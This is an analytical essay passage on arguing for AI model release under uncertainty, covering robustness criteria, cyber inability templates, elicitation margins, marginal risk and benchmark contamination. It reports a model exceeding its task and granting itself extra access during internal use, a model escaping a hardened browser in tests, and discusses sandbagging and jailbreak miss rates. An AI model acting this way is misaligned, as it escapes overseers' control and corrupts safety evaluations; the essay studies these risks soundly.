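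The developer could also count the harm that withholding the model would fail to prevent. For instance, the model might help defenders find security flaws before attackers do. Suppose that withholding would leave 0.2 units of such harm unprevented each year, and that vetted release, which brings 40% of the benefit of open release, would leave 0.12. If the true figures can exceed these estimates by the same fraction as *c* and *m* can exceed theirs, robustness is about 5.5 for vetted release, 4 for withholding and 2.2 for open release. Vetted release is more robust than withholding whenever withholding would leave more than about 0.11 units of harm unprevented a year, and a critic can examine whether that is plausible. But this approach treats failing to prevent an attack as equivalent to helping with one. Many people would disagree with that, and whoever set the limit of 1 unit probably had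 only harm from the model in mind.

Each addition involves a judgment that someone can reject, so it helps to know how an option does under several rules. *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (2024) examines how well the best choice under one rule performs under another. If benefit and harm count equally, vetted release has the smallest maximum regret across the four futures, and its worst total is only one unit below that of withholding, the maximin choice.

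### Comparisons on climate and water problems

*Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) compared info-gap and RDM by applying both to the same choice between paths for greenhouse gas emissions, given that the climate might change abruptly past some threshold. The two methods led to "similar but not identical" recommendations, although they differ in the order of analysis and in how they treat gains and losses.

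Moshe Sniedovich, the critic of info-gap, reviewed a draft of this study in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011). The draft compared four strategies in 2,662 futures, using a standard climate-economy model with an added risk that a major Atlantic current would collapse. Sniedovich objected that the team could check every strategy in every future (10,648 results in all), so it didn't need a method that searches only near an estimate. The objection is fair, and it also applies to the release example, where anyone can calculate the harm for every *c* and *m*.

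*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) compares decision rules for climate policy using 100 climate-economy models assembled from published components. The study found the best emissions policy for each model, then calculated how each policy would do if each of the 100 models were true. The policy with the smallest maximum regret reaches full decarbonization in 2050, nearly thirty years before the policy that maximizes expected welfare with all the models treated as equally likely. On average, emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused about four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little. The highest regrets came from models in which warming does lasting damage to economic growth.

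Minimax regret led to more caution in this case, so critics need not see it as a way to excuse risk. It favors whichever option has the less serious mistakes. Which option that is depends on the exchange rate in the release example, and in the climate study on whether the analyst includes models with lasting damage to growth.

Water planners have also made several comparisons. Roach, Kapelan and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Robust Optimization and Info-Gap Methods for Water Resource Management*, report that Matrosov and colleagues (2013) applied info-gap and RDM and got a different best plan from each. Matrosov and colleagues also noticed that an analyst who raises all the uncertain quantities together leaves many possible combinations untested.

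Roach and colleagues tried to fix this in a comparison based on a water supply zone in Sussex, England. They ranked scenarios for supply and demand by severity, started the info-gap analysis from the middle of each ranking, and expanded it to neighboring combinations until every route ended in failure. They compared this with robust optimization, in which an algorithm designs plans and scores each one by the share of all combinations in which the risk of a shortage stays acceptable. The optimized plans were cheaper at every level of robustness. Roach and colleagues attribute this to info-gap's stricter test, which doesn't count acceptable futures that the search can't reach from its starting point. But the info-gap analysis was also limited to plans that people had drawn up beforehand, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra cost came from the test.

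### How the measure of robustness changes the ranking

*How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (Herman, Reed and colleagues, 2015) examines four choices that analysts make within any of these methods: how to generate plans, which futures to test them against, how to measure robustness, and how to identify the uncertainties that matter. In a case study of water supply in North Carolina's Research Triangle, different choices led to substantially different plans.

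The local utilities wanted reliability above 99%, restrictions on water use in fewer than 20% of years, and low worst-case losses. Reed and Herman (2016), in *Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change*, report that only one measure of robustness selected a plan that met these requirements. That measure counts the futures in which a plan meets all the requirements at once. It was built from the utilities' requirements, so it is unsurprising that it served them best, but some of the measures that did worse were in common use.

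The developer can build a similar measure by requiring at most 1 unit of harm and at least 1 unit of benefit. If it draws *c* and *m* evenly from 0 to 1, vetted release meets both requirements in 52% of futures, open release in 6% and withholding in none. Vetted release also comes first on the logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1, with 94%, compared with 50% for open release and zero for withholding.

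McPhail and colleagues compared ten measures on three problems: 72 plans for Adelaide's water supply, 19 policies for operating Lake Como in Italy, and 11 flood protection plans for a hypothetical Dutch river. For each pair of plans, they checked whether two measures ranked them the same way. Maximin and minimax regret agreed on 89% to 98% of pairs for the lake and the river, but on only 46% for Adelaide. Most of the disagreement for Adelaide came from ties, because many of the plans had zero reliability in the worst scenario and maximin treated them as equal.

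The a fortiori rows of the release table have a similar weakness. If the developer concedes that *c* and *m* are both 1, open and vetted release both fail, and a pass-or-fail result doesn't show that open release causes 20 times as much harm.

McPhail and colleagues advise matching the measure to the decision. They recommend a pass-or-fail measure for a hard constraint, such as a city not running out of water, and a regret measure when people worry about paying for more protection than they turn out to need. A release decision involves both concerns, so the developer has reason to rule out the options that exceed the limit on harm first, then use regret to compare the rest.

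### Which method to use first

In *Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues interviewed World Bank project leaders and concluded that it is impossible to prescribe one method in general. They recommend choosing from a menu of methods according to a project's lifetime, cost and vulnerability. For a release decision, it makes sense to start with the method that takes the least work and try another only if the first doesn't settle the dispute.

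An a fortiori argument takes one line of arithmetic. It is enough when the option stays within the limit at every possible value of the disputed quantity, and the evidence for the other numbers doesn't depend on the value the developer has conceded. Vetted release passes at *c* = 1, so if the estimates of attempts and safeguards hold up, reviewers can stop arguing about the capability tests. Open release fails at *c* = 1, but this doesn't show that it exceeds the limit, because the true value of *c* may be far lower.

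The next step is to calculate a break-even value and give it to reviewers, if they have an independent way to judge it. For vetted release with *c* at 1, they need to know whether the safeguards miss more than 20% of attempts, and they can hire their own red team to find out. For open release, they would have to judge whether *c* is above 0.2, and a critic who distrusts the capability tests has no obvious way to do that. If both numbers are disputed, the developer should give reviewers the limit on *c* × *m* instead of a separate margin for each. An info-gap value is worth adding only if the developer can defend its estimates and its view of how large the error in each might be.

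A wide search for failure conditions takes much more work, which would be wasted with only two uncertain numbers. It is more useful when many quantities are uncertain, when nobody knows which ones matter, or when the developer can still change its plans. Reed and Herman found that growth in demand affected the success of the North Carolina plans more than rainfall and river flows did, so analysts who looked only at the climate could have missed the main threat. They also found that plans designed by a search algorithm were more robust than plans people had specified in advance.

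How much a developer should spend on a search also depends on which option it already favors. Jim Hall, who worked on the climate comparison, writes in a seminar abstract that robustness is "seldom cost free" and argues that analysts should compare options on both their robustness and its cost. Vetting customers gives up 6 units of benefit a year, so a developer that plans to vet them can gain at most about 6 units a year from a search that shows open release to be safe. A developer that plans to release openly could avoid a loss of more than 40 units if a search revealed that *c* was 1 and *m* was 0.5, so it has much more reason to fund one.

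## Granting that the model is as capable as feared

An inability argument does not count safeguards, so in the release example *m* must be 1. Open release then exceeds the limit even at the estimated *c* of 0.02. Vetted release stays within the limit if *c* is at most 0.2, but not if the developer concedes that *c* is 1. The developer must either concede a lower *c* or use another kind of argument.

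### A cyber inability argument, step by step

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out an inability argument for cyberattacks, claim by claim. The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They left this claim unquantified because they thought nobody could yet reliably connect test scores to a numerical risk. They separated familiar kinds of attack, which experts can list, from new kinds, for which the developer has to rely on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline quickly.

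For familiar attacks, the developer describes risk models, each consisting of an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technically trained person with no security expertise wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the AI would not raise this person's skill to the next level, "cybersecurity apprentice". It should test at least the easiest risk models, because an AI that can't help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. This argument assumes that attacks rank in roughly the same order of difficulty for AI as for people.

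The developer next chooses capture-the-flag exercises as proxy tasks. In these exercises, the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. People at each skill level attempt the tasks without AI to provide baseline scores. The developer then decides how to test the model (alone, with hints from a human overseer, or as an assistant to human volunteers), runs the tests and compares the results with the apprentice's score.

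| Step | What the developer claims | What it assumes about elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk models | The list includes the easiest ways to cause serious harm | Nothing |
| Proxy tasks | A model that fails the tasks could not help with the real attack | The model fails because it lacks the ability |
| Baseline scores | A score no higher than the apprentice's means no dangerous help | The score is close to the model's best |
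| Test settings | The settings cover the ways attackers would use the model | Attackers will not build a much better setup |
| Results | The model scored no higher than the apprentice | Testers brought out all the ability that matters |

Goemans and colleagues make the last assumption explicit and split it into two claims, that the testers tried hard enough and that the model was not sandbagging. They also claim that nothing else could hide the model's ability, but their template includes no evidence for this.

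To show that they tried hard enough, testers keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further effort brings little improvement. They also watch public leaderboards for better techniques, and outsiders review their records. But skilled attackers may keep their best techniques secret, and a government may have better training data, such as a private database of software flaws. Goemans and colleagues address both problems by setting the danger threshold conservatively.

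### Safety margins and stronger test versions

A developer can allow for a limited amount of hidden capability by setting a conservative threshold, below the score at which it thinks the danger begins. Users may then get more out of the model than the testers did, and the argument still holds if the difference is no larger than the gap between the two scores. This is an a fortiori argument, because if the model is safe at the largest shortfall the gap can cover, it is also safe at any smaller one. The inability argument for vetted release has a tenfold margin of this kind.

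It is hard to know how large the margin should be. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, illustrate how small shortfalls can compound. If testers get only 90% of what is possible from each of nine aspects of a test, such as tools and reasoning settings, and the shortfalls multiply, they see 39% of the model's ability. The margin would then have to cover a factor of about 2.6, although no single shortfall looked serious. Gringras and Salahshoor caution that in practice the aspects interact and one can compensate for another. The margin also shrinks after release as people build better tools, which matters most for models with downloadable weights because the developer can't take them back.

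Developers can also test a stronger version of the model than the one they release, for example by removing its refusals or fine-tuning it on the dangerous tasks. If a version that never refuses still can't carry out an attack, neither can the same model with refusals added. This argument holds even if users find jailbreaks, as the critic expects, because jailbreaks are prompts that get past refusals.

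Fine-tuning is less conclusive. Goemans and colleagues note that the examples may not suit the model, which might have succeeded with a strategy the testers never considered. They also note that the training may not carry over to new tasks. An attacker with better examples could get further. The stronger version therefore fully answers the objection about refusals but only partly answers the one about elicitation.

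Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 makes another comparison of this type, concluding that the model "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond the company's most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. That is reassuring only if access to Opus 4.8 is at least as restricted as access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then offering only to selected organizations. In the release example, a model with *c* = 1 passes under vetted release, but a model with *c* = 0.5 fails under open release because it causes 2.5 units of harm.

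### A checklist of failures

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the cyber template to compile a checklist of 19 ways an inability argument can go wrong, covering faulty reasoning, uncertainty about the future, gaps in coverage, and cognitive biases.

A safety margin helps with some of these flaws. When a developer learns that similar tests have missed abilities in the past and trusts its own result less, it can correct for its overconfidence directly by assuming the model has some hidden capability. But a margin doesn't help if the argument uses "uplift" in a stricter sense in its main claim than in the supporting claims, leaves out malicious insiders, or is circular, as when a test's designers assumed that AI lacked the ability they were testing for.

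Confirmation bias can make a margin useless. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a developer that notices its proxy task is unusually difficult and replaces it with an easier one. If the developer had kept a task so hard that weak and strong models both scored zero, multiplying the score by ten would still have given zero.

They also asked 50 simulated experts, all run on the small language model GPT-4o-mini, how likely each of the template's eight objections was to hold. The simulated experts gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the objection that a scheming model could get past fine-tuning. Agreement among copies of one model is weak evidence, and the template was never a finished safety case.

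If a small fragment of a safety argument has seven independent parts, all of them necessary, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each part. A reviewer who is 90% sure that elicitation was good enough can't be more than 90% sure of an inability argument that depends on it, however strong the rest is. If the developer can justify release even after conceding hidden capability, the reviewer no longer needs the claim that elicitation was good enough.

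### Safeguards and access limits

A developer that stops claiming its model is unable to cause harm needs evidence that its safeguards work on a model as capable as the critic fears. As OpenAI prepared to release its Astra model in September 2026, its *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for an earlier model. If *m* in the release example were the remaining 8.5%, with *c* at 1, vetted release would cause 0.425 units of harm and pass, while open release would cause 8.5 and fail. The real miss rate could be lower, because OpenAI also uses classifiers that check for misuse, or higher if attackers share a jailbreak that works.

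Safeguards also have to cover every route to the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an eleven-month gap, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Contractors may be much less likely than the public to attempt an attack, so the gap may not have caused much risk. But evidence about how well the filters work did not apply to those chats. In the release example with *c* at 1, vetted release exceeds the limit if more than about 16% of serious attempts come through a route with no safeguards.

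Limiting access reduces the number of attempts. With *c* at 1 and *m* at 0.05, vetted release stays within the limit until there are 20 serious attempts a year, four times the estimate. The developer can audit its screening without knowing how capable the model is, which makes this argument better suited to a critic who distrusts capability tests. Theft of the model's weights would defeat both the screening and the safeguards, so the case also depends on the developer's security.

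### Marginal risk

Another argument for releasing a dangerous model is that attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, so one more model adds little risk. This marginal-risk argument is sometimes correct. If a rival offers an equally capable model as a free download, withholding this one may prevent no harm.

However, conceding hidden capability weakens the comparison. Two models with the same test scores may not be equally dangerous if one can do more than its scores show. The developer would have to argue that the rival's model has at least as much hidden capability, and the critic has no more reason to trust tests of hidden capability than the original scores.

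The more common objection is that each release can be used to justify the next. Suppose attackers always use the most capable model available, and each developer's safeguards miss 5 of 100 serious attempts a year. Suppose also that a new model is allowed to add up to 0.1 units of harm to what is already possible. The first model has a *c* of 0.02 and causes 0.1 units. Each later developer can then raise *c* by another 0.02. After ten later releases, the total is 1.1 units, above the original limit, and after forty-nine it is 5, even though every developer met its own test.

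Measuring uplift can hide the same process. Goemans and colleagues suggest comparing what people can do with the model to what they can do with only internet search. If developers instead let the comparison group use existing AI models, each release would make the next one look less dangerous.

Two developers with equally capable models can also each use the other's model as an excuse. If attackers can switch freely between the models, each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change nothing, even though withdrawing both would prevent the harm.

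A limit on the total avoids these problems. The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* included a claim about "absolute" risk, meaning the risk if every AI developer had similar models and practices. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, agreed with that claim in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the August edition's coverage of both absolute and marginal risk. An absolute limit would stop the tenth developer in the example only if that developer accepts it. If it doesn't, the others gain little safety by holding back, which is a problem for regulation or agreements between companies to solve.

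### When nobody can rule the danger out

Developers have based several release decisions on the assumption that a model had a dangerous capability, though they had not confirmed it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether the model needed these protections, but could not rule out the need as it had for earlier models. That July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

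OpenAI later extended this approach to future models. According to *Future OpenAI models likely to pose "high" cybersecurity risk, it says*, the company was preparing as though each new model could reach "High" in cybersecurity. Its models' scores on a capture-the-flag exercise had risen within months from 27% for GPT-5 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in exploiting software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The November versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's announcement,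 Fable is generally available with strong cyber and biology safeguards, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos. An argument for offering both therefore can't rest on a difference in the underlying model's capabilities.

OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model before it had confirmed that the model was as capable as feared. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" capability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and expanded its monitoring. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. In expert-led tests,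 Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release, but Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that access to the most advanced functions would be restricted.

That result doesn't depend on good elicitation. A model that breaks into a hardened browser is able to do so, even if the testers used poor prompts. Weak elicitation can undermine a finding that a model is safe, but not a finding that it is dangerous.

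A precautionary classification of Critical assumes only that the model meets a minimum level of capability. OpenAI's definition sets no maximum, so the model might be much more capable than that. Safeguards that are adequate for a model just above the minimum may not be adequate for one far above it. The classification also has a drawback if the assumption is wrong, because OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security work.

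### Anthropic's claim about automated research

Anthropic has relied for longer on its models' inability when assessing the risk from automated research. It worries that AI able to do AI research by itself could drastically accelerate progress, adding to many other risks. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models had a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It used AI research as an early proxy for other fields and argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research.

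Most of Anthropic's tests were too easy to measure this ability in the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

In its May 2026 review, METR accepted the report's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "<50%", so an employee who saw almost no chance gave the same answer as one who put it at 49%. METR suggested adding an option below 1%. Five of the 16 employees initially chose a higher range, and Anthropic followed up with them individually. In the end, 15 employees were below 50%, and one never answered the question directly. METR thought that the follow-ups and the survey's wording could have lowered the answers, though it had no reason to believe that Anthropic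 had pressured anyone strongly. It also doubted, based on its earlier trials with programmers, that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work.

Better survey answers would not have met another of METR's objections, that AI could speed up progress enormously without fully automating research. AI might carry out all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research. METR also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields.

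METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. Outside evidence persuaded it, including its own evaluations and the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field. Evidence from public use can support a later review, but it isn't available when a developer first decides to release a model.

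The tests became even less informative with Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, a summary of that model's system card, it exceeded the best human performance on every automated research task in Anthropic's suite. Anthropic still concluded that the model could not replace its researchers, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quoted a similar admission about a newer internal model. Anthropic was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". It was running out of tests that its models fail, which an inability argument needs.

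One replacement was CoBench, which tests whether a model can diagnose problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Mowshowitz reports that the internal model, Model 2, scored 62.8%, while Anthropic thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. The 22-point difference is uncertain evidence of a safety margin, because the 85% is a judgment and the score may not track overall ability closely. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, lower than the earlier Mythos Preview's 54.8%.

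Anthropic also watches for automation doubling the pace of AI progress. It treats a doubling as an early warning, since the danger it has in mind is at least a thousandfold effective increase in scale within a year. The threshold therefore leaves a large margin, but the developer still has to act once the threshold is reached. Mowshowitz expects companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. The changes in the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) include an updated threshold for automated AI research.

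That public edition said that AI had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called a doubling plausible, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

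According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's separate study of the company put the acceleration at roughly twofold, with a range of about 1.3 to 3. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded from it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Outsiders can't easily check either view because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

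## Granting that test answers were memorized

Conceding that the model memorized its tests can lower *c*, raise the miss rate *m*, or do both, depending on which tests it memorized, whereas conceding hidden capability always raises *c*.

### Inflated skill, dangerous text and memorized refusals

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public code repositories, where the original fixes are public too. OpenAI suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it already knew about it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task over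 15 turns. All three reproduced the human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks.

A model that has memorized answers to a hacking test is probably worse at hacking than its score suggests. Assuming memorization therefore makes it easier for the developer to argue that the model lacks dangerous skills, so it isn't a concession to the critic. The pessimistic assumption is that every correct answer reflected real skill. If the model still scores below the danger threshold, any memorization only strengthens the developer's conclusion. If it scores above the threshold, the developer has to show how much of the score came from memory. Suppose the threshold is 20% and the model solves 30 of 100 tasks. If it solved 13 of them from memory, it solved 17 of the other 87, or about 19.5%, which is just under the threshold. To use that lower figure, the developer needs evidence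 that the 13 answers were memorized.

Subtracting memorized answers from a model's score is also unsafe if those answers are what an attacker wants. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced exact details of the fix, including the corrected code. A model that could recall instructions for making a toxin this precisely would be dangerous even if it couldn't work out any of the steps itself. The developer could reply that whoever collected the training data must have had access to the text, so attackers could find it too. That may be true, but the text may since have disappeared from the internet, or a novice may not know where to look.

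Memorization weakens a safeguards argument more than it weakens other safety arguments. A model trained on a test's harmful requests may refuse those requests and still answer others, so its refusals in the test are not evidence about *m*.

### Searching the training data

Developers usually look for contamination by searching for overlapping text. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes a training dataset, sets out a typical procedure. The researchers convert the test questions to lower case, remove common words, and list every run of 13 words in what remains. They discard standard exam instructions and runs that also occur in the benchmark's own training questions. Then they search the training data for the remaining runs.

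Searching training data for exact matches to test questions finds copies but not paraphrases. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) searched for shared runs of 13 words and found matches for under 0.3% of the questions in nine of twelve tasks. It also removed the matching training data, retrained a model, and argued that a model can't have memorized a test that doesn't overlap with its training data. That follows only if overlap includes more than these 13-word matches. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, discussions, fragments of solutions and synthetic data can remain after exact copies are removed.

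Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much these searches miss. They examined about 260 gigabytes of data used to train Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. For each test problem, they retrieved the training texts closest in meaning and had a language model judge whether learning to solve one would be enough to solve the other. They found such "semantic duplicates" for 76% of the problems in CodeForces and every problem in MBPP, two programming benchmarks. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

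The researchers then tested whether the duplicates affected test scores. They split MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, into two halves of 125 problems and wrote four reworded versions of each problem in one half. They put these 500 texts into a training set of 10,000 examples, a concentration based on what they had found in Olmo 3's data. After ten passes through the data, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the *other* half than the same models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the gap came from the model trained on clean data getting worse.

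In separate experiments, training on reworded logic puzzles barely helped on the ZebraLogic benchmark, while training on reworded MBPP problems also raised Olmo 3's score on a different programming test from 55% to 67%. The model seems to have learned some real programming from the MBPP problems, so a developer couldn't dismiss all of that gain as memorization.

Test authors can make filtering easier by adding a canary string, a unique marker that developers can search for to find text containing the test and exclude it from training. The string doesn't help if someone copies the questions without it, or if a developer's filter fails. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test questions word for word in one of Olmo 3's training datasets, an error the model's developers have since fixed.

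### Private tests and rewritten questions

Keeping a test off the internet prevents most accidental leaks, but to test a closed model, evaluators usually have to send their questions through its developer's servers. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators withheld their private questions from Claude Fable 5 because of Anthropic's new data retention policy. Publishing half of a test and keeping the other half private is also risky, because scores in the MuSR experiment rose on problems that had no copies in the training data.

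A replacement test may have other faults. After giving up on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which seemed less contaminated. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the new test's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks rejected correct solutions and others accepted incomplete ones, so the errors could make a model look weaker or stronger than it was.

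Testers can also rewrite questions so that a memorized answer becomes wrong. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model's training data contained most of the questions and answers from CharXiv, a test about scientific charts. Anthropic altered 100 items, for example by asking about the second-lowest series on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview scored higher on the altered items than on the originals, as did models from Google and OpenAI. Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to have contributed much to the score. This is good evidence against simple recall of answers, but weaker evidence against the broader effect that Spiesberger and colleagues found, because practice on the original questions could make close variants easier too. Anthropic left out the result for another test, MMMU-Pro, because it couldn't write comparable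 variants for most of the questions.

A lower score on rewritten questions also doesn't prove that a model memorized the originals. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared answers to differently worded versions of the same questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the median model answered 94% of the questions correctly in their original wording, but only 78% correctly in every wording. The original wording was not consistently easier, though. On every benchmark, models got some questions wrong in the original wording but right in most of the others.

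*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of variation into a benchmark of 544 questions that people find easy. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes each group of four questions as one original and three variants with different wording, objects or layout. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on all the variants.

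Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions for the exam, so memorized answers are an unlikely explanation for the drop. Much of the drop is arithmetic. If a model gets each question right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will answer all four questions in a group correctly only 89% of the time, even with one try at each. The exam measures consistency, so a low score doesn't show that a model memorized anything.

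Consistency still matters for safeguards because attackers can rephrase a request. If each wording has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries five succeeds about 23% of the time. With *c* at 1, vetted release would then cause 1.1 units of harm, which exceeds the limit. The developer therefore has to measure *m* for a whole attempt, including retries, rather than for a single request.

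### How much memorization a release can tolerate

When nobody knows which answers a model memorized, the developer can assume different amounts of memorization and check whether the conclusion changes. For SWE-bench, Anthropic had an AI auditor estimate how likely each solution was to be memorized, based on signs such as copied comments, then recalculated the scores at every possible cutoff for excluding problems. At one strict cutoff, which removed 8% to 15% of the problems, Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. This supports the claim that Mythos Preview is better than Opus 4.6 at these tasks, but it doesn't address OpenAI's objection that the absolute scores have lost their meaning.

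A similar calculation works for safety tests. Suppose the safeguards missed 50 of 1,000 test attacks, which gives the release example's estimate of 0.05 for *m*. A critic claims that the model had memorized a share *q* of the attacks and blocked all of those from memory. All 50 misses then came from the remaining attacks, so the miss rate on unseen attacks is

*m* = 50 / (1,000 × (1 − *q*)).

| Share memorized (*q*) | Miss rate on unseen attacks | Harm from vetted release, *c* = 1 | Harm from open release, *c* = 0.02 |
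|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 7.1% | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 12.5% | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 20% | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 2.5 | 1 |

Even with *c* at 1, vetted release stays within the limit unless the model memorized more than three-quarters of the test (*q* > 0.75). That is a strong claim for the critic to make about a test the red team wrote last month, but not about one that has been public for years. At *q* = 0.75, only 250 attacks are informative, and allowing for chance at 95% confidence lowers that threshold to about 0.7.

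If the safeguards blocked every attack, the formula misleadingly gives a miss rate of zero for any *q* below 1. But if *q* were 0.99, only ten attacks would have tested anything, and blocking all ten is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 26%. A perfect score on an old public test is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks.

Estimating *q* for a safety test is also hard. For BrowseComp, which requires searching the web, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview without search tools or extended reasoning. The model still got 24% right. Some of these answers came from long deductions, so Anthropic counted only short responses and took 15.1% as a better upper limit on memorization. This method doesn't work for refusals, because a model doesn't need tools to refuse a request it has never seen.

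The bound also assumes that unseen attacks in the test resemble real ones. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that claims about a model's reliability should specify the users and the conditions of use. Zhao treats security as a separate matter, but the point applies even more strongly to attackers, who choose their own conditions. The MuSR result gives a specific reason to doubt the assumption. If training on some of a test's attacks also helps the model block the others, even the unseen attacks will make the safeguards look more effective than they are. If real attacks get through twice as often as unseen test attacks, vetted release exceeds the limit once *q* passes 0.5. If they get through four times as often, any memorization puts it over the limit.

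The formula also assumes that, without memorization, the memorized attacks would have succeeded about as often as the rest. Manski's worst-case bounds allow for the possibility that all of them would have succeeded.

### Anthropic's alignment tests for Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) assessed whether Claude Mythos Preview might take harmful actions on its own. Part of the evidence came from alignment tests, which check for behavior such as deception. Anthropic considered two ways these tests could become unreliable. The model might train on the tests, or staff might keep adjusting its training until the results improved. In either case, the model might do well on the tests but not in similar situations outside them.

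To prevent the first problem, Anthropic used canary strings to exclude public alignment datasets from training, and did not create training data that copied or nearly copied its alignment tests. To limit the second, it kept its alignment audits and monitoring separate from the work of fixing problems. When an audit reveals a problem, staff write a small new test that reproduces it and try fixes on that test. The training data for the fix come from a third source, so the audit can still serve as a fresh check.

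Anthropic applied this approach after Mythos Preview sometimes gave itself extra access or went beyond its task during early internal use. The company added training exercises that penalized such behavior, and designed them without checking them against its tests. Any later improvement in real use would then have to come from something more general than memorized answers. But Anthropic also disclosed that the most concerning behavior had appeared in complex internal work and not in its test suite. This may matter more to a critic than contamination, because it suggests that even unseen test items did not closely resemble real use.

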